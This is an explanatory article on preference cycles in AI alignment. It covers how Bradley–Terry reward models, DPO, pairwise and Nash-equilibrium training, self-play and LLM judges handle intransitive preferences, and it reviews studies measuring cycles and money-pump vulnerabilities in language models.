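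Xiao and colleagues argue that this explains why reward training works well in practice, since many datasets have only one label per pair. That seems too reassuring, because one person's label says little about what most people prefer. Replacing labels with majority choices also makes the eleven-option chain worse. Each step becomes a certain win for the later response, and x0 becomes certain to beat x10. The switching point moves from m = 4 to

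$$m=\frac{0.5-0}{1-0.5}=1,$$

so x10 comes first whenever people compare neighbours more often than they compare the ends. The majority vote throws away the information that people were nearly divided about each step and nearly unanimous about the ends. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because no response beats all the others.

A response's Borda count gives more weight to opponents that appear more often in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes two equally large groups of people who disagree about two responses, with a third response that appears only rarely. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. Such a small change is enough because the first two are almost tied, with a direct split of 50.2% to 49.8%. The paper's theorem also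 assumes that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently. That assumption does not hold when comparisons are between neighbours in a chain, where x1 to x9 all win exactly half of their comparisons but can still have different scores.

### Direct preference optimization has the same limits

Direct preference optimization also gives each response a score, though only implicitly. If π(y) is the chance that the trained model writes response y, and π_ref(y) is the chance that the reference model does, then that score is

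$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

β sets how strongly training holds the model close to the reference. Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's. The remaining differences add to zero around any loop, as before. Raheja and Pochhi say the method removes the approximation that a reward model generalises to new responses, but keeps the approximation that pairwise preferences can be converted into a score for each response. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the implied scores follow the same weighted Borda count.

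The formula also shows how far a small preference can move a language model. Suppose β is 0.1 and people compare only neighbours in the chain. A gap of 0.405 between two scores then multiplies the odds of writing the later response rather than the earlier one by e^(4.05), or about 58. If the reference model wrote all eleven responses equally often, the trained model would write x10 about 98% of the time. If people also compared x0 with x10 directly, as often as they compared each pair of neighbours, the model would instead write x0 about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the same scores with the usual penalty has the same ideal solution, although real training may stop well short of it.

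### Has anyone tested this in a trained reward model?

The results about cycle sums and Borda counts are theorems. The percentages for the chain follow exactly from the Bradley–Terry formula, but they are based on invented judgments and a model that can score each response independently. A neural network has to score responses using features it also uses for other prompts. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a linear function of fixed features can't always reproduce Borda count.

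Sharing features could help or hurt. In the earlier example, where each response adds one caveat, the network might have learned from other prompts that people dislike answers with ten caveats. Or it might have learned only that one more caveat is slightly better. The fitted scores in the chain rise by equal amounts, so a model that only counted caveats could produce all of them. Such a model could train on only x2, x3 and x4 and still predict that x10 beats x0 98% of the time.

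The closest experiment seems to be one in which Pukdee and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on artificial comparisons of 16 items, built so that no scores could fit them exactly. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the networks' scores moved closer to the best Bradley–Terry fit, and the average error in the predicted percentages fell from 10.2 points to 6.6. On similar data that followed Bradley–Terry, the error fell from 6.9 points to 2.8. This supports the theory that more data moves the scores toward the best compromise rather than toward people's actual preferences, but the experiment did not use a chain or test a comparison missing from the data.

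Pukdee and colleagues also warn that Bradley–Terry may be a poor model when someone makes the better response by editing the worse one. Adding a caveat at each step is this kind of editing.

No published experiment seems to have trained a language-model reward on a chain of small improvements and then compared its prediction for the two ends with people's direct judgments. Such a test would need judgments on the steps and on the ends for many prompts, and several models trained with different values of *m*. Ordinary accuracy tests can't replace it if their comparisons come from the same source as the training data. On neighbouring pairs, the model that puts x10 first is right 60% of the time, the highest accuracy any model can achieve in predicting which response people will choose.

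## What happens when a model learns the comparisons themselves?

A pairwise preference model evaluates two responses together, so it can represent a cycle, which fixed scores cannot. Developers can train a language model against the comparisons until it settles on a mixture of responses, which can be stable even when the comparisons are cyclic. They can also use the comparisons directly to decide which of two drafts to keep, but a cycle can then make the selection loop or let the order of the comparisons determine which draft wins.

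### A utility for pairs

In ordinary utility theory, a person prefers x to y when u(x) − u(y) is positive. In the early 1980s, the mathematician Peter Fishburn replaced this difference with a function v(x, y) of both options. It is positive when the person prefers x to y, and swapping the options reverses its sign:

$$v(x,y) = -v(y,x).$$

Mathematicians call such a function *skew-symmetric*. The difference u(x) − u(y) is one example, and the log-odds that x beats y are another. But the values of v around a loop need not sum to zero, so v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) can all be positive.

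Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, suggests why someone might have such preferences. A person compares what she gets with what the rejected option would have given her, and large regrets count disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose the payoffs of three gambles depend on which of three equally likely events happens.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
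|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Gamble B | $2 | $1 | $3 |
| Gamble C | $1 | $3 | $2 |

Picking A over B leaves her $1 better off in each of the first two events and $2 worse off in the third. If regret grows with the square of the difference, the third event counts for 4 and the other two for 1 each, so she prefers B. For the same reason, she prefers C to B and A to C, so her preferences form a cycle. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more would cycle in the opposite direction, as with the dice that beat one another in a circle.

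### Arrows on a circle

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* builds a skew-symmetric function into a language model. Its General Preference Model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow pointing to a place on a circle. The log-odds that A beats B are

$$s(A,B)=\lambda \sin(\theta_A-\theta_B),$$

where θ is the angle of a response's arrow and λ is a scale that depends on the prompt. To represent Condorcet's three-way loop, put A at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°. A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A, because 240° plus 120° is a full turn. The sine of 120° is 0.866, so a scale of 0.8 gives log-odds of 0.693 in all three comparisons, or a two-thirds chance of winning.

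Longer lists combine several circles, and with enough circles the model can represent any set of pairwise strengths. A model that processes two responses at once needs 4,950 passes to compare every pair among 100 responses, and its answer may change with the order of the two texts. The General Preference Model is faster because it processes each response once and then calculates the comparisons by arithmetic. Swapping two responses always reverses its result exactly.

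*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested this on the constructed cycles described earlier, in which a different criterion can decide each pair. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of scores can get more than two comparisons right in a loop of three, so the best Bradley–Terry result was close to the maximum of 66.7%. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same small collections of examples, so the test shows that the General Preference Model can store a cycle, but not that it would predict one for a new prompt.

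The evidence from ordinary data is more mixed. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the new design raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. In one experiment, language models trained with the new design won 48.3% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo, while models trained on Bradley–Terry scores won 44.2%. But the models trained with the new design gave longer answers, and after a correction for length they won only 37.7%, while the Bradley–Terry models won 42.2%.

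A model that can represent a cycle still needs data about the cycle. Suppose we train the two-number version only on neighbours in the eleven-option chain, and it spaces the arrows evenly. It can fit the data perfectly at many different spacings by adjusting λ.

| Angle between neighbours | Predicted: each response beats the one before | Predicted: x10 beats x0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 60% | 97% |
| 20° | 60% | 40% |
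| 27° | 60% | 29% |

A scalar model fitted to the same data always predicts 98% for the last column. The pairwise model could predict almost anything in this range, and only direct comparisons of distant responses would show which prediction is right.

### A ranking plus a cycle

The two-number version can't represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. An arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle behind it, and the arrows of a cycle never all fit inside one half-circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists help but that, for any fixed length, some cycles still leave no room for such a winner. Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score:

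$$s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)+c(A,B).$$

The cyclic term c works like the General Preference Model. Because the size of c is limited, a response with a high enough score beats every response in the cycle.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. The log-odds are 0.405, 0.847 and 2.197, for a cycle sum of 3.45. Each option's score is its average log-odds against all three options, counting 0 against itself. The scores are −0.60 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.45 for C. Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves 1.15 in each comparison, a third of the cycle sum. The data therefore combine a ranking, with C first and A last, and a cycle that favors A over B, B over C and C over A by equal amounts.

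The gains from separating the two parts are small so far. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of the earlier test, the hybrid averaged 57.6% with a small base model, compared with 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%, respectively. In one variant of the larger model, removing a constraint that the theory requires raised the average by 0.6 points, so differences of this size may not mean much.

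Training also did not cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. The theory assumes that the cyclic arrows average to zero, but in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51). As a result, a response's strength against an average opponent depends partly on its own arrow, so the cyclic part contains some of the ranking.

### A mixture that nothing beats

If every response loses to another, there is no best one to train towards. In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues published a solution called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game in which two players each submit a response and want the judge to prefer theirs. The language model should choose responses with the probabilities that give it the best chance against the strongest opponent. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*,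 explain that John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees a mixture of responses that no opponent beats more than half the time. This mixture is the game's *Nash equilibrium*. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to always choose that response.

In the three-option example, let a, b and c be the shares of A, B and C in the mixture. To tie with A, the mixture must make up for B's losses to A, which are 10 points worse than even, with C's wins, which are 40 points better. So 0.1b = 0.4c, and b is four times c. To tie with B, it needs 0.1a = 0.2c, so a is twice c. The shares are therefore 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. We can check this by calculating how often each option beats the mixture:

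$$\begin{aligned}
A:&\quad \tfrac{2}{7}(0.5)+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.6)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.1)=0.5\\
B:&\quad \tfrac{2}{7}(0.4)+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.5)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.7)=0.5\\
C:&\quad \tfrac{2}{7}(0.9)+\tfrac{4}{7}(0.3)+\tfrac{1}{7}(0.5)=0.5
\end{aligned}$$

C has the highest average win rate, so a reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons would rank it first. But it has the smallest share in the equilibrium. Each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B has the largest share because it beats C, and C beats A by the widest margin.

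For the eleven-option chain, the equilibrium again depends on the 44 pairs that the example leaves open. If people prefer the later response 60% of the time in all of these pairs, the mixture is two-thirds x9 and one-sixth each of x0 and x10. A user would get x10 one time in six, even though 90% of judges prefer x0 to it. If the preference for the later response instead falls steadily as the two responses get further apart, and eventually reverses, the mixture contains only x0 to x4, each between 17% and 25% of the time. Training to equilibrium thus removes the need to break the cycle, but it doesn't determine how far along the chain the model should go.

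In practice, developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which extends Nash training to image generators, applies a penalty of strength τ to both players. If the starting model in the three-option example chooses each option equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium becomes about 20% A, 52% B and 28% C. B beats this mixture 54% of the time, whereas without the penalty no option would beat the equilibrium mixture more than half the time.

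### Why self-play can circle

A natural way to look for the equilibrium is *self-play*, in which the model generates responses, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. But if the model mostly writes A, then C wins most often and training moves the model towards C. B then wins most often, and after that A. *GARIP* (2026) describes the general result that, in games of this kind, the model orbits the equilibrium without reaching it, although its average over time converges.

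A short calculation shows why. Let uᵢ be option i's chance of beating the current mixture, minus one half. Each round multiplies the option's probability πᵢ by e^(ηuᵢ), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Write π* for the equilibrium and measure its distance from the current mixture by D = Σπ*ᵢ log(π*ᵢ/πᵢ), a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One round changes it by

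$$D_{\text{new}}-D_{\text{old}}=\log\sum_i \pi_i e^{\eta u_i}-\eta\sum_i \pi^*_i u_i .$$

The last sum is zero in the three-option example, because the equilibrium ties with every mixture. The logarithm is never negative, because the current mixture ties with itself and the exponential function curves upward. So the distance to the equilibrium never shrinks. The model circles the equilibrium at an almost constant distance when the steps are tiny, and spirals outwards when they are larger.

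Using the average would mean keeping many versions of a large model, which Chen and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. Three of the six methods they compare have a guarantee for the final model. The other three have one only for the average, including SPPO, the self-play method that both *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* use in their experiments.

The penalty for drifting pulls the model back towards its starting point in every round, so the orbit becomes an inward spiral that converges to the penalised equilibrium. Developers can get closer to the true equilibrium by gradually reducing the penalty or moving the reference point. *GARIP* uses a running average of past play as the reference, and its advantage appears only in games where simple self-play produces cycles.

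Chen and colleagues instead use an "optimistic" method, in which each update uses a prediction of the next one. When the model starts close to one option in an evenly matched three-way loop, it first oscillates and then approaches the equilibrium quickly. Their proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every possible response a positive probability. That seems unrealistic for language models, which can write many bad responses that no equilibrium would include.

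*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses a game that changes during training. The first round uses only the ranking, and later rounds gradually add the cyclic part. With a small preference model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on one benchmark from 43.0% to 44.75%. But the paper's convergence theorem, too, covers only the average over rounds.

### A Markov chain instead of an opponent

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash training is pessimistic because it prepares the model for the worst possible opponent. In their alternative, the model starts with one response and moves to another at random, favouring responses that people prefer to the current one. The chance of moving from x to y is proportional to y's probability under the starting model times e^U(x,y), where U(x,y) is larger the more people prefer y to x.

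If U is the log-odds that y beats x, and the starting model chooses A, B and C equally often, the three-option example gives these probabilities.

| Current response | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 6% | 84% |
| B | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| C | 3% | 68% | 29% |

The most likely path is from A to C, C to B and B back to A, so the sequence of responses keeps circling. But the probability that the sequence is at each option settles at about 24% for A, 40% for B and 36% for C. Drawing a response from this mixture gives a stable policy, while following the sequence would mean revising the same text forever. The mixture is not a Nash equilibrium, since B beats it 55% of the time.

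Koriyama and Liang prove that the probabilities always settle, and they guarantee faster settling when the comparisons are closer to fitting a single score per response. If such scores explain all the comparisons, one step gives the same result as reward-based training. When the cyclic part is small, two steps capture most of its effect. This could save a lot of computing, because each step in training a large model is computationally intensive.

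### Accepting one edit at a time

All these methods produce a policy that chooses responses with fixed probabilities. A developer can also skip the policy and use the judge to revise a text directly, keeping each edit that the judge prefers to the previous version. In the eleven-option chain, a judge that always follows the majority accepts all ten edits and ends at x10. If the next suggested edit deletes all the caveats, the judge accepts that too, and the process starts again from x0. The loop wastes computing time, and it could cost money if someone charged for each edit.

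In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025), the same language model proposes a revision and then judges whether it is better. The process stops at the first rejection or after ten rounds. This stopping rule offers some protection if the judge's answers vary. If the judge accepted each step in the chain 60% of the time, the process would reach x10 in only 0.6% of attempts. The rule offers no protection if the judge always gives the majority's answer.

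Cayir and colleagues also compared distant versions directly. The fifth revision beat the original in every comparison and beat the second revision 81% of the time. When the model revised without a judge, the fifth version beat the second only 33% of the time. Stepwise judging therefore seems to have produced real progress by the judge's own standard, with no sign of a reversal over five steps. But the judge became less reliable as the revisions continued. When shown the same pair again, it repeated its earlier choice 100% of the time for the first revision, but this rate fell to 80% within four revisions and to about 50% near the end.

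People's ratings give more reason for concern. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) followed texts through ten rounds of edits by language models and found that too many insertions, even correct ones, made people like a text less. This result resembles the chain of caveats. But annotators rated the improvement after each batch of edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have approved every small step and then preferred the original.

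### Knockout tournaments

A judge can also choose among finished responses by knockout. With three responses, the judge compares two first, then compares the winner with the third. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the response left for the second match always wins. If A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. The order still matters a great deal with the percentages from the earlier example and one judgment per match.

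| Response that waits | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 28% | 27% |
| B | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| C | 6% | 28% | 66% |

Anyone who controls the draw can exploit this. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025) describes "tournament fixing", in which someone rearranges the draw so that a favoured player wins.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to pick one of eight answers. Several language-model judges each compare two answers on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the majority decides the match. The same rule made Dina, Ellie and Fumi form a cycle, so the majority votes could cycle even if every judge were consistent. The method still gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and Guan and Du found that an unlucky draw rarely mattered.

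Eight answers form 56 triples, so even if 95% of triples were transitive, each question would have about three intransitive ones on average. These may do little harm on tasks like competition mathematics, where a cycle among wrong answers makes no difference if a correct answer beats them all. Open-ended writing has no correct answer to beat the rest, so how the answers are paired could matter more there.

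Using a fixed opponent creates a related problem. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 language models by how often each beat a baseline model, and the ranking changed with the baseline even though the models' overall win rates contained no strict cycle. When the researchers compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. But comparing every pair takes more matches. With eight answers, it takes 28, while a knockout takes seven.

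## Do today's language models show cycles that could be exploited?

Language models often contradict themselves about how much better one option is than another, but much less often about which one is better. Clear preference cycles therefore seem uncommon. But an agent that pays and accepts money according to its own estimates can still be money-pumped if those estimates contradict each other.

### Steps that don't add up

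Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a spectrum argument in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of a customer, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare, and two priced offers for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Each model stated how much the second offer's price would have to change for the customer to be indifferent between the two. An answer of +$40 means that the second offer is $40 better, because raising its price by that much would make the two equally attractive.

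They then placed a third offer between the first two and asked about each half of the path. If the model gives every item one value in dollars, the answers for the two halves must add up to the direct answer. The difference is a cycle sum, measured in dollars instead of log-odds.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers to reduce sampling noise. They made 96 comparisons per model and called two results unequal if the difference was too large to attribute to noise at the 95% level. Even a perfectly consistent model would show unequal results in about 5% of comparisons. They counted a reversal only if the direct answer clearly favoured one offer and the path clearly favoured the other.

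| Model | Path and direct answer unequal | Reversed | Average gap with 2 steps | Average gap with 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 3.6% | 16.2% |

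Even a reversal is not always a cycle. Suppose a model rates the middle offer $30 above the first, the last offer $10 below the middle one, and the last offer $5 below the first. The first two differences add up to +$20, but the direct answer is −$5, which is a reversal. The answers still rank the offers consistently, with the middle one best and the last one worst. A clear cycle among three offers, however, always produces a reversal. The share of these comparisons that contain a clear cycle is therefore no higher than the reversal rate, which ranges from 0 to 4.2% depending on the model.

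The last two columns come from a smaller test with finer steps. It used two changes in an apartment's floor area and two in a flight's travel time, each divided into as many as 16 steps. The gap is the difference between the path and the direct answer, as a percentage of the average price of the two end offers. In all six models, the gap was larger with 16 steps than with two. The estimates are rough because there were only four paths, and for Claude Opus 4.8 the 16-step figure could plausibly be from 3% to 33%.

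One possible cause is a fixed bias, such as always rating the second offer $5 too high. A direct answer would contain that error once, and a 16-step path would contain it 16 times. The gap between the two would be 15 times as large with 16 steps as with two. Llama's gap grew about 21-fold, though from a very small start. The gaps of the other five models grew only two to four and a half times, so a fixed bias fits their results poorly.

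The models were less consistent when the type of question changed. Ford and colleagues also asked the models for the most the customer would pay for each item alone, then subtracted the listed prices to see which offer was better and by how much. The result differed from the direct comparison in 41.7% to 87.5% of cases and reversed it in 2.1% to 12.5%. An agent could therefore choose a different offer depending on the wording its software uses to ask about the customer's preferences, even if the answers to each type of question contain no cycle.

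### Losing money without a reversal

An agent that ranks items consistently can still lose money if the amounts it places on the differences between them are contradictory. Suppose a model values flight B at $30 more than flight A, and flight C at $30 more than flight B, but values C at only $40 more than A when it compares them directly. All three answers fit the same ranking, with C best and A worst, but the first two imply that C is worth $60 more than A.

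Suppose an agent holds a ticket for A and trades on these amounts. It pays a seller $29 to swap A for B, then another $29 to swap B for C. The seller then offers A plus $41 for C, and the agent accepts because it values C at only $40 more than A. The agent has A again and has lost $17. If the direct difference were larger than the sum of the steps, the seller could make money by trading in the opposite direction.

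The agent has no cycle among the flights alone, but it has one among combinations of flights and money. The first column of the table matters more than the second for this kind of exploitation. Claude Opus 4.8 gave unequal amounts in about two-thirds of the comparisons, and a seller might be able to exploit each of those.

These losses depend on assumptions that the experiment did not test. The agent would have to trade on its average answer and give the same amount when a seller asks the question in reverse. Ford and colleagues also assume that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which may not hold for a customer who can barely afford the more expensive offer.

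### One ranking, several rankings or none

Many researchers treat a model's inconsistent choices as noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers: which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. The researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and gave the options random labels.

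Suppose each option has one score, and the model adds random noise of the same kind to every score before it chooses. If A beats B at least half the time, A's score must be at least as high as B's, so A should beat C at least as often as B does. By similar reasoning, if B also beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Together these give *strong stochastic transitivity*:

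$$P(A \text{ over } C) \ge \max\{P(A \text{ over } B),\ P(B \text{ over } C)\}.$$

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models fell short of this condition and compared the result with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. In nearly every case, the models fell short by more than noise could explain. This held when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so the failures don't come only from mixing different prompts. Position bias could still contribute, because a preference for whichever item comes first can distort comparisons within a single order.

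A model can fail this test without having a cycle. The second adviser from the first section, who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, would fail it despite having a clear ranking. So would someone with a single ranking who makes more mistakes on some pairs than on others. But Chawla and colleagues report at least one real cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

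They suggest a model may switch between several consistent rankings, much as the adviser picked whichever meeting place was closest that day. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to four-fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the driverless-car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

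The rankings in such a mixture do not necessarily represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. That looks like confusion about a fact. Switching between rankings also cannot explain every failure. Gemma 4 31B failed the single-ranking test on the driverless-car dilemmas, but fitting the mixture model to its answers produced only one ranking.

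Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two short situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices per model. They read each model's probabilities for the two possible answers directly, so there was no sampling noise.

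In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a consistent ranking. Leaving aside exact ties, the other 24 each contain at least one cycle. The choices were still far from random, because if a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs in a set, only about one set in 400 would be free of cycles. GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of its 12 sets.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. The apparent conflict with the result from Chawla and colleagues comes from a difference between the tests. Wasson and colleagues required an exact fit, which a model can fail even if it has a clear ranking. For example, a model that chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 60% ranks A above B above C, but its choices violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture fits them. Chawla and colleagues tested only whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking, and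 their mixture also allowed for random mistakes.

Averaging may also explain part of the difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. The averages combined different situations as well as different orders, so we can't tell which hid the cycles. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model has no term for wording or order, so some of its rankings may reflect the prompt.

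The order of the situations had a large effect on the moral choices. Swapping them changed the ranking or which principles formed cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second-least bad. Position bias could therefore have produced some of the 24 cyclic sets.

### Cycle rates for investments and answers

Three other studies report how often a model's choices among three options form a cycle. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove position bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku formed a cycle in 14.3% of cases. The other 11 models did so in at most 4.3%, and four of them never did.

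Position bias was much stronger than any tendency to cycle. When the two investments were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, almost always chose the same label. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than both also changed how strongly every model preferred one of the original two over the other.

Models that judge text also show cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to compare long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's judgments formed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 15.3%. The paper does not describe correcting these rates for the order of the answers. In a separate test, swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by almost two percentage points but barely changed GPT-4o's. The two models with more cycles were also more sensitive to order, which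 suggests that position bias contributed to the cycles.

An earlier study (Xu et al., 2025) tested older judges on responses to many kinds of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three responses came from models of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 20.9% to 22.9%.

| Study | Cycle rate | Rate if the model chose at random | Averaged over both orders? |
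|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | 0–14.3% | 50% | Yes |
| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7–15.3% | 50% | Not described |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | 25% | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | 25% | Yes |

The rates are not directly comparable. The first two studies test only cases where the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Choosing randomly between A and C then completes a cycle half the time. Xu and colleagues count every set of three responses, and a random judge would make a quarter of these sets cyclic. If the options come in random order, a 15% rate on the first measure corresponds to just under 6% on the second.

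GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore did little better than chance. The order of the responses affected its judgments on more than 96% of instructions, so its cycles are weak evidence about its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles are better evidence, because some occurred even when swapping the responses changed none of the three judgments. For this stronger judge, averaging over both orders reduced violations by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random.

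When Xu and colleagues compared whole models by averaging over all the instructions, none of the 1,140 possible sets of three among the 20 models formed a cycle. A judge can therefore rank models consistently overall even when its judgments of particular responses cycle. If developers train on those judgments, the cycles on individual prompts matter more than the overall ranking.

Xu and colleagues recommend ranking models by comparing every model with every other. They also designed a version that matches a new model mainly against others of similar strength. In a ranking of 20 models, this version needs 5 match-ups per new model instead of 19, and it agrees with human votes almost as well.

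### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. It represented those preferences with one underlying score per outcome plus random noise, the kind of statistical model that Chawla and colleagues later rejected. The two results are compatible, because a single score can be inexact and still become a better approximation as language models improve.

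The 2026 results partly support this trend. On the measure Chawla and colleagues used, Gemma 4 31B was closer to a single ranking than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B in all four tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B was closer than Qwen 2.5 14B on jokes and cities, but about twice as far away on the driverless-car dilemmas. The models in each pair differ in both generation and size, so these comparisons can't show which made the difference.

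Claude Opus 4.8 had the most unequal results in the offers test, but this is easy to misread because a model with steadier answers will show more statistically clear differences even if the differences are small. Ford and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers were, on average, from the best single set of dollar values. For apartments, the error was 1.6% to 2.2% of the price for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5, and 2.8% to 6.1% for the three open-weight models. For hotels, it was about 19% to 20% for the first three models and 23% to 45% for the open-weight models. There was no such pattern for flights.

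Reasoning before answering may also reduce cycles. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, and Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter answer, so their cycle rates may be too high for models that reason first. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models were more consistent with the standard conditions for rational choice than models that answered immediately. Its overall score combines transitivity with three other conditions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer cycles.

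Xu and colleagues, however, had found that asking a judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made its preferences less transitive. Those judges were older models without the extensive reasoning training that newer ones receive, so the result may no longer hold. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee consistent amounts. In the offers test, GPT-5.5 could use hidden reasoning but still gave unequal answers in 38.5% of comparisons.

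### Bets, trades and memory

A Dutch book exploits contradictory probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities would allow one. The researchers asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked 30 scenarios for violations of three rules, including the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%.

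Another rule is that a score of at least 95% can't be more likely than a score of at least 90%. Suppose a model gives the first a probability of 30% and the second 25%. A bookmaker could charge the model 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the score is at least 95%, and buy from it, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the score is at least 90%. Whenever the model's ticket pays, the bookmaker's does too, so the bookmaker always makes at least 5 cents.

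When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, violations fell to 3 of the 30 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 for Gemma 4 31B, probably because the model's earlier answers were in its context. If it has just given rain a 60% chance, it can easily calculate that no rain must have a 40% chance.

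Memory may help less with a long preference cycle. When a model gives two probabilities that add up to 110%, the error is visible as soon as it gives the second. In the eleven-option chain, the contradiction appears only when the agent compares x10 with x0, so a record of past trades protects the agent only if it checks each new offer against every option it has held.

Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities but placed no bets, and none of the other experiments led a model through a series of trades. These experiments therefore show opportunities for exploitation, but not how much an agent would lose. A direct test would give a model an item and a budget, offer it trades around a suspected cycle, and record how often it refused each one. It would have to do this both with and without showing the model a record of its earlier trades.

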